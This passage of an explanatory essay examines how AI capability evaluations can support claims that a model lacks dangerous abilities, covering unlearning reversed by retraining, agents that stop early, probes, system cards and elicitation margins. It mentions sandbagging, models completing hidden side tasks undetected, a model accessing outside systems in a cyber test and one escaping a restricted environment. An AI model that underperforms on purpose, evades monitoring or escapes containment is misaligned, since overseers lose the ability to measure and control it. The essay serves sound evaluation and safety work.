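| Dates of 20th-century events | Older (RMU) | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
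| Dates of 20th-century events | Newer combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The cybersecurity and biology questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. After the older method was used to remove this knowledge, the model scored only slightly higher than that. Retraining on other facts then restored about 90 percent of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity and 62 percent in biology, so the low scores could easily have led a tester to conclude wrongly that the knowledge was gone.

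Training on less closely related material can also have this effect. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of a model's performance on the biology questions returned after 200 steps of retraining, and that none of the methods it tested prevented this. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the original scores.

The form of the new text may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers came back after training on sentences with the same structure but about different people or things, and not after training on text about the original people or things in a different format. A developer who checks only whether later training data mentions the removed subject could therefore undo the removal by accident.

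### When retraining recovers little

The newer combination in the table lost much less of its effect. Only 18 percent of the accuracy it had removed in cybersecurity came back, and 9 percent in biology. It also did less damage to the rest of the model. In cybersecurity, the older method cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 65.1 to 52.8 percent, while the newer combination left it at 64.7 percent.

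Xiao and colleagues explain the difference through the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Most of the variation in these numbers follows a few broad patterns that many texts share. Older methods mainly change those patterns, and retraining on similar text quickly changes them back. The newer combination includes a step that directs the changes toward smaller patterns specific to individual facts, which retraining on other facts hardly changes. When the researchers instead protected other sets of patterns of the same size from change, more of the knowledge returned, which supports their explanation.

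Xiao and colleagues tested this resistance mainly against retraining, and they left several other ways to recover the knowledge, including clever prompts, to future work. The models had only eight or nine billion weights.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a control that helps distinguish revealing knowledge from teaching it. It retrained models on a tenth of the material that had been removed from them, and gave the same retraining to a control model that had never seen any of it. The control learned little, so the models that recovered much more must have kept some of the material. Models treated with one of the newer removal methods stayed close to the control throughout.

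The best evidence that strong elicitation can uncover almost no capability comes from models that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text about potentially dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering substantially limited what the models learned from this training, whereas existing safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps. On unrelated tests, the filtered models did as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

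A poor quiz score is stronger evidence of ignorance in this case because the researchers knew what had gone into the model and had reason to expect ignorance before testing. A serious attempt to prove them wrong also mostly failed. But the result applies only to what the model had learned. The model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, and none of the defenses in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

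### Agents that stop too early

An agent can also fail because it stops while it could still make progress. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 software-security tasks with up to 2,000 turns (model responses) per attempt. Automatic checks awarded up to 16 points for confirmed progress toward the final goal.

Under the usual rules, a run ends when the agent replies without using a tool, for instance to say it can get no further. More than 90 percent of runs ended this way, with turns left. The researchers reran the tasks with software that told the agent to continue each time it stopped. The average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

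Many runs gained nothing from continuing. Among those that continued after a stop, 46 percent of the DeepSeek runs and 54 percent of the MiMo runs made further progress. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 points in turns 101–200 but only 0.04 points in turns 501–600. By then, about 42 percent of its turns were just another stop.

The agents' notes may have contributed to this. When the record of a run grew too long, the model wrote a summary and started again from it, and these summaries often described a goal as impossible. DeepSeek later reached 10.6 percent of the goals it had judged impossible, and MiMo reached 13.7 percent, so at least one in ten of these judgments was wrong. In comparable runs without such a judgment, they reached 21.8 and 28.7 percent. The judgments therefore had some predictive value, but the comparison exaggerates it, because it counts successes from the whole run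 when there was no judgment and only later successes when there was one.

Kang and colleagues tried a two-part remedy. The software restarted the agent from a summary whenever it kept stopping, and they instructed the agent to list any judgment of impossibility in that summary as unproven. They tested this on 21 of the tasks, all of which a stronger model had fully solved. The table shows the share of possible points that each model earned, with its progress over three runs combined.

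| Condition | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends when the agent stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Software tells the agent to continue | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Software tells it to continue, with the remedy | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Continuing accounts for most of the improvement, especially for DeepSeek. But the remedy made the most serious outcomes more likely. Neither model fully solved any of these tasks under the usual rules. With the remedy, DeepSeek solved 9.5 percent and MiMo solved 23.8 percent.

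An attempt by DeepSeek cost an average of $0.21 under the usual rules and $2.82 with the remedy. Even the higher amount is trivial for a criminal, so a safety test that ends the first time the model stops saves very little money for what it misses. The evidence for the remedy itself is weaker. When the researchers made DeepSeek summarize its work much more often, the remedy no longer beat simple continuation, scoring 5.49 points against 5.68. The study also covers only two models and one type of software.

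### Can internal activations reveal a missing ability?

Because a model's answers can leave out so much, testers might look inside it, as doctors use electrodes to find signals in a discomplete injury. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is correct.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models roughly 1,700 factual questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. On about 9 percent of the questions, a model never gave the right answer, yet when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The formula for repeated failures puts the success rate below 0.3 percent after 1,000 failures in a row. That bound would be correct for the model's answers but misleading about what the model had stored.

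Some of these cases could be luck. One question asked who made the Volvo B58, a bus, and the list contained only six different answers, two of them correct. A probe that ranked them at random would put both correct answers in the top two places one time in 15. But luck can't explain the overall result, because the probe beat every method based on the model's outputs for all three models. Its average advantage ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma, so one model's gap doesn't reliably predict another's.

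Other studies have found similar gaps. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the right answer in 74 percent of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2 percent by chance. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a user's request called for, such as looking something up or changing a record. The probes were right on all three parts of the classification at least 92 percent of the time, while the models did much worse when asked directly. But a model that recognizes that a request calls for a calculation may still be unable to do it.

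A model may not use information that a probe can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with the property of interest, or that later stages of the model may not use the information. An electrode on a leg muscle avoids the second problem. A probe usually reads a signal partway through the model, but the electrode records at the end of the pathway, so a response to the patient's effort shows that the command arrived.

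Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six models through training to see when they began to use the information that probes could read. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes could read the answers to simple tasks almost perfectly. The largest model's outputs, however, started close to guessing and became good only at the end of training. A tester who relied on the probe would have credited the model with an ability long before it appeared in the model's outputs.

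Xun also tried to push the models toward an answer by changing their activations along the pattern the probe had read. This technique, called steering, had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, made the answers worse in four, and improved them in one. Xun used the simplest form of steering, so a more elaborate one might have worked. The result shows that finding a signal doesn't give testers a way to make the model use it, whereas epidural stimulation let paralyzed people move even when recordings had found no signal.

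Removing information is another way to check whether a model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the patterns a truthfulness probe relied on with those that affected the model's answers. Only about 12 percent of the probe's top patterns were also among those that most affected the answers. Removing these shared patterns changed 13 to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing patterns that only the probe relied on changed about 6 percent. The difference was smaller (12 versus 8.5 percent) on statements the researchers hadn't used to choose the patterns.

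A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence of absence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found parts where a probe could read little about the count, yet changing the activations there changed the answer. A tester who relied on the probe would have wrongly concluded that those parts played no role.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether a probe could improve the models' accuracy. Using it to choose the best of the 1,000 answers to each question raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, because the right answer was often missing from the list. When they added the right answer, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. Someone who already had a short list of possible answers could therefore use these models to find the right one more often than the models' own answers would suggest.

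## What a supportable claim of absence has to state

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and doctors have to plan treatment, even though no test can show everything the model or the patient can do. The best defense of sentinel tests is that they let people make these decisions in time. An examiner needs only a pin, some cotton and a gloved finger to grade an injury, and hospitals in different countries can compare the results. Electrical recordings detect more than this exam does, but the results depend heavily on which methods a laboratory uses.

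OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar case for AI. Because OpenAI releases models often, it relies on "scalable evaluations", automated tests of tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability. It checks the results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts. If a model scores below the warning level on the automated tests, OpenAI's safety advisers may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

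A false negative on the automated tests can therefore prevent the deeper check that would have exposed it. The spinal exam has the same weakness, because its rules don't prompt the examiner to look for hip movement in a patient with no function at S4–S5. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives, which should catch some of these errors. OpenAI's procedure may change, since the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

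The defense works for decisions that someone can easily correct, such as choosing which models need slower tests or which patients to examine again for a drug trial. It doesn't cover a decision to drop a precaution or stop looking, especially if nobody can reverse it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Suppose a negative result leaves a 9 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability that would cause $1 billion of damage. A precaution that fully prevents the damage is worth $90 million on average. The result could justify skipping a precaution that costs $200 million but not one that costs $1 million.

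### Two negative claims

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes two levels of risk from chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic writes that it has "determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold."

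The automated tests do little to support this claim, because the model did well on them. In one, it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than 90 percent of the human participants did. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so only failure would have been evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The claim depends mainly on expert judgment. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made overoptimistic plans, made mistakes that only an expert would catch, and rarely produced new ideas. Better prompts and software reduced some of these problems, but the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained.

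In another exercise, by contrast, five teams used the model to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise.

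Most testers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects had somewhat worse weaknesses than the final one. Anthropic holds its judgment "with some uncertainty" and still restricts access to some of the model's biology capabilities. The evidence supports the narrower claim that experts who worked with the model did not find it able to replace the best specialists.

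Anthropic describes its automated tests in enough detail for readers to work out how much a failure would have meant. On the RNA task, the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. Failing all eight would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to 31 percent.

The choice of threshold can also make a partial success look like a failure. One test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. To reach even the lower of the test's two concern levels, a model must meet every criterion for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 did so for one, which might be all an attacker needs. Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work, and plans to retire the test.

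OpenAI made a much broader claim in April 2025: "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability." In cybersecurity, a model at this level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The claim covered all of OpenAI's models and three fields of risk, but OpenAI gave no test results or number of attempts to support it.

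The same document calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. A lower bound can't show that a capability is absent, so OpenAI must also have judged that its models were too far below the threshold to reach it with better elicitation. That judgment was plausible in 2025, but readers need to see the reasoning behind it.

The word "currently" also limits how long the claim is useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the new model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This doesn't make the 2025 claim false, but anyone still relying on it then would have been badly out of date.

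A report of what testers found is easier to defend than a claim about what exists. Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" by Mythos 5.1. To judge how reassuring that is, a reader still needs to know how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging if it happened.

### When developers could not rule a capability out

Developers have sometimes taken precautions without waiting for proof. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that it was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. One of OpenAI's models had also accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

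Two weeks later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The early precautions were justified here, but one case can't show how often such precautions are unnecessary.

Anthropic took a similar approach to the lower weapons level. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 does and applies the matching safeguards. In the document's summary, however, Anthropic states as a judgment that the model has them. Reporting an assumed capability as present is safer than wrongly reporting one as absent, but it could mislead someone comparing models.

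Anthropic also labeled one result inconclusive. On a test of its ability to run an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that would indicate a risk of harmful manipulation. But models were already scoring near the top of the test, which used simulated people as targets. The label resembles "not determinable" on the spinal worksheet, although an examiner uses that grade when a result is missing, whereas Anthropic had a result and doubted it.

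A safety case can also use arguments other than the lack of a capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including restricted computing environments and monitoring.

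According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because thin testing becomes a reason to wait.

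This approach still depends on claims of absence. A developer that relies on a restricted environment has to show that the model can't get out of it, and testers who find no way out may have missed one. One of OpenAI's research models escaped such an environment in July.

### Testing with at least a user's resources

Testers can make a negative claim easier to support by limiting it to particular users. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests using a test team at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. For example, 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

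The team also needs at least the same access. OpenAI's guidance calls for the strongest available settings and supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also train the model further, since attackers will be able to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commonly state in their policies that they intend to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities.

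The comparison between testers and attackers is much less convincing when the attacker is a government with a large team of specialists. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such attackers keep their skills secret, so testers can't know whether they have matched those skills. Testers also lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model's weights.

No test team can match everyone who might work on a published model. Redwood Research suggests that if a model stays on the developer's servers, the tests should be repeated as methods improve. The developer can then respond to a new danger by changing the safeguards or withdrawing access.

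A test team that matches human attackers can't rule out danger from a model acting on its own, because the model may use methods the team didn't think of or hold back during the test. Redwood Research considers training a model on some dangerous tasks and testing it on others. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model holds back on only one task, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the training may not correct the holding back.

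A developer can instead argue that a model can't selectively underperform in this way. Redwood Research thought this was true of the models available when it wrote, but the argument is getting weaker. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected.

### Effort and safety margins

A test team's failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless the team tried hard enough, and nobody can yet measure how close testers came to a model's best performance. Testers can count hours, dollars and attempts, but a team could spend a thousand hours on poor methods. Users have often got around a model's refusals within days of its release, even though its developer had tested those refusals extensively.

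In one case, better supporting software improved a model's results much more than repeated attempts did. In a set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Barnett and Thiergart recount that after researchers on Project Naptime gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

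Testers could report how the score changed as they put in more work. If the second hundred hours raised it as much as the first, they stopped too soon. But if the score had leveled off, they may only have reached the limit of their method. They could also report how often they recovered abilities that other researchers had hidden in a model, as in the experiments with password-locked models, which would measure their skill at finding abilities of that kind.

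Another way to allow for imperfect elicitation is to leave a margin below the danger threshold. If a 50 percent success rate would be dangerous and better elicitation might double the measured rate, testers should treat anything above 25 percent as possibly dangerous. Redwood Research accepts somewhat incomplete elicitation if the margin covers the shortfall. OpenAI similarly proposes using a conservative upper bound on how a model that may be holding back would otherwise score.

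The right size for the margin is hard to determine. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 14-fold on the first attempt alone. If 70 percent had been the danger threshold, even the initial 5 percent would not have been low enough. A 14-fold margin would flag many harmless models, but a twofold margin would have been far too small for this one. Testers should base the margin on the gains that better elicitation has brought on similar tasks, and say which gains they used.

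### A worked claim

Suppose an exam board wants to let pupils use a small AI model, Reader 2.1, to read out and explain the questions in an arithmetic exam. The board will allow this only if the model can't do long multiplication for them, and it decides that a success rate of 5 percent on 12-digit numbers would be too high. The testers might submit the one-page claim below. The model and all the results are invented. The right-hand column gives the spinal worksheet's equivalent of each entry.

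| Entry | Claim about Reader 2.1 | Counterpart on the spinal worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Multiplies two 12-digit numbers correctly less than 5 percent of the time, under the conditions below | Grade |
| Model version | Reader 2.1, build of November 3, 2026, on the standard exam laptop | Patient's name |
| Date of test | November 10, 2026 | Date of exam |
| Tools and limits | No internet, calculator or code; up to 4,000 tokens per answer | None |
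| Routes covered | Answering at once; writing out the working; following two worked examples | The listed test points |
| Attempts | 500 random problems per route, one attempt each; none correct | The score at each point |
| Upper bound | 0.82 percent on each route, with 95 percent confidence for all three together | None |
| Control | A larger model known to multiply well got 485 of 500 right under the same limits, with written working | None, though the examiner uses the face for comparison |
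| Effort | Two mathematics teachers spent 20 hours each improving the prompts; pupils have two hours | Examiner's name only |
| Partial ability | 97 percent correct on two-digit numbers, 31 percent on four-digit numbers | Zone of partial preservation |
| Missing results | 14 runs crashed; testers replaced them with new runs | "Not testable" |
| Not tested | Splitting a problem into smaller ones; repeated questions; further training | Comments box, if the examiner uses it |
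| Expiry | May 10, 2027, or any earlier change to the model, laptop or limits | None |

The upper bound is about a sixth of the board's limit. The gain from Project Naptime was larger than that margin, but it came from new software around the model, which the board can keep off its laptops. Further training is also unlikely in the exam room. The testers therefore have good reason to exclude both, as long as the board controls the laptops.

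The first item under "not tested" is more worrying. A pupil could split each 12-digit number into four groups of three digits, ask Reader 2.1 for the 16 smaller products, put the right number of zeros after each and add them up. Reader 2.1 might get many of these products right, since it is good at two-digit problems. The pupil would be doing part of the work, so the board has to decide whether this counts as cheating. If it does, the testers need to test this method before the board relies on the claim.

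Repeated questions are less of a problem. At the upper bound, a pupil who asked the same question 20 times would have at most a 15 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once, and couldn't easily tell which answer was right.

Crashed runs don't count as failures, so the claim could not have covered a route on which every run had crashed. The entry for partial ability keeps readers from concluding that Reader 2.1 can't multiply at all, much as the zone of partial preservation keeps them from concluding that a patient with a complete injury has no movement below the injury.

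The worksheet covers effort less well. It includes the examiner's name but has no entry for the examiner's skill or the patient's ability to cooperate, although both affect the result.

The spinal worksheet doesn't have to list the tools used because examiners everywhere follow the same method, but AI testers have no such standard and have to describe theirs. The worksheet also doesn't need an upper bound or expiry date, because doctors can use the exam date to look up how often such a grade changes in registries of past patients.

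The testers of Reader 2.1 had no registry to consult, so they had to choose an expiry date by judgment. Developers face the same choice, and METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of developers' safety policies.

Some changes require a new assessment before the next scheduled review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for one when a significant change, such as publishing a model's weights, means the old report no longer reasonably applies. If the exam board adds a calculator to the laptops the day after the test, the claim about Reader 2.1 expires that day.
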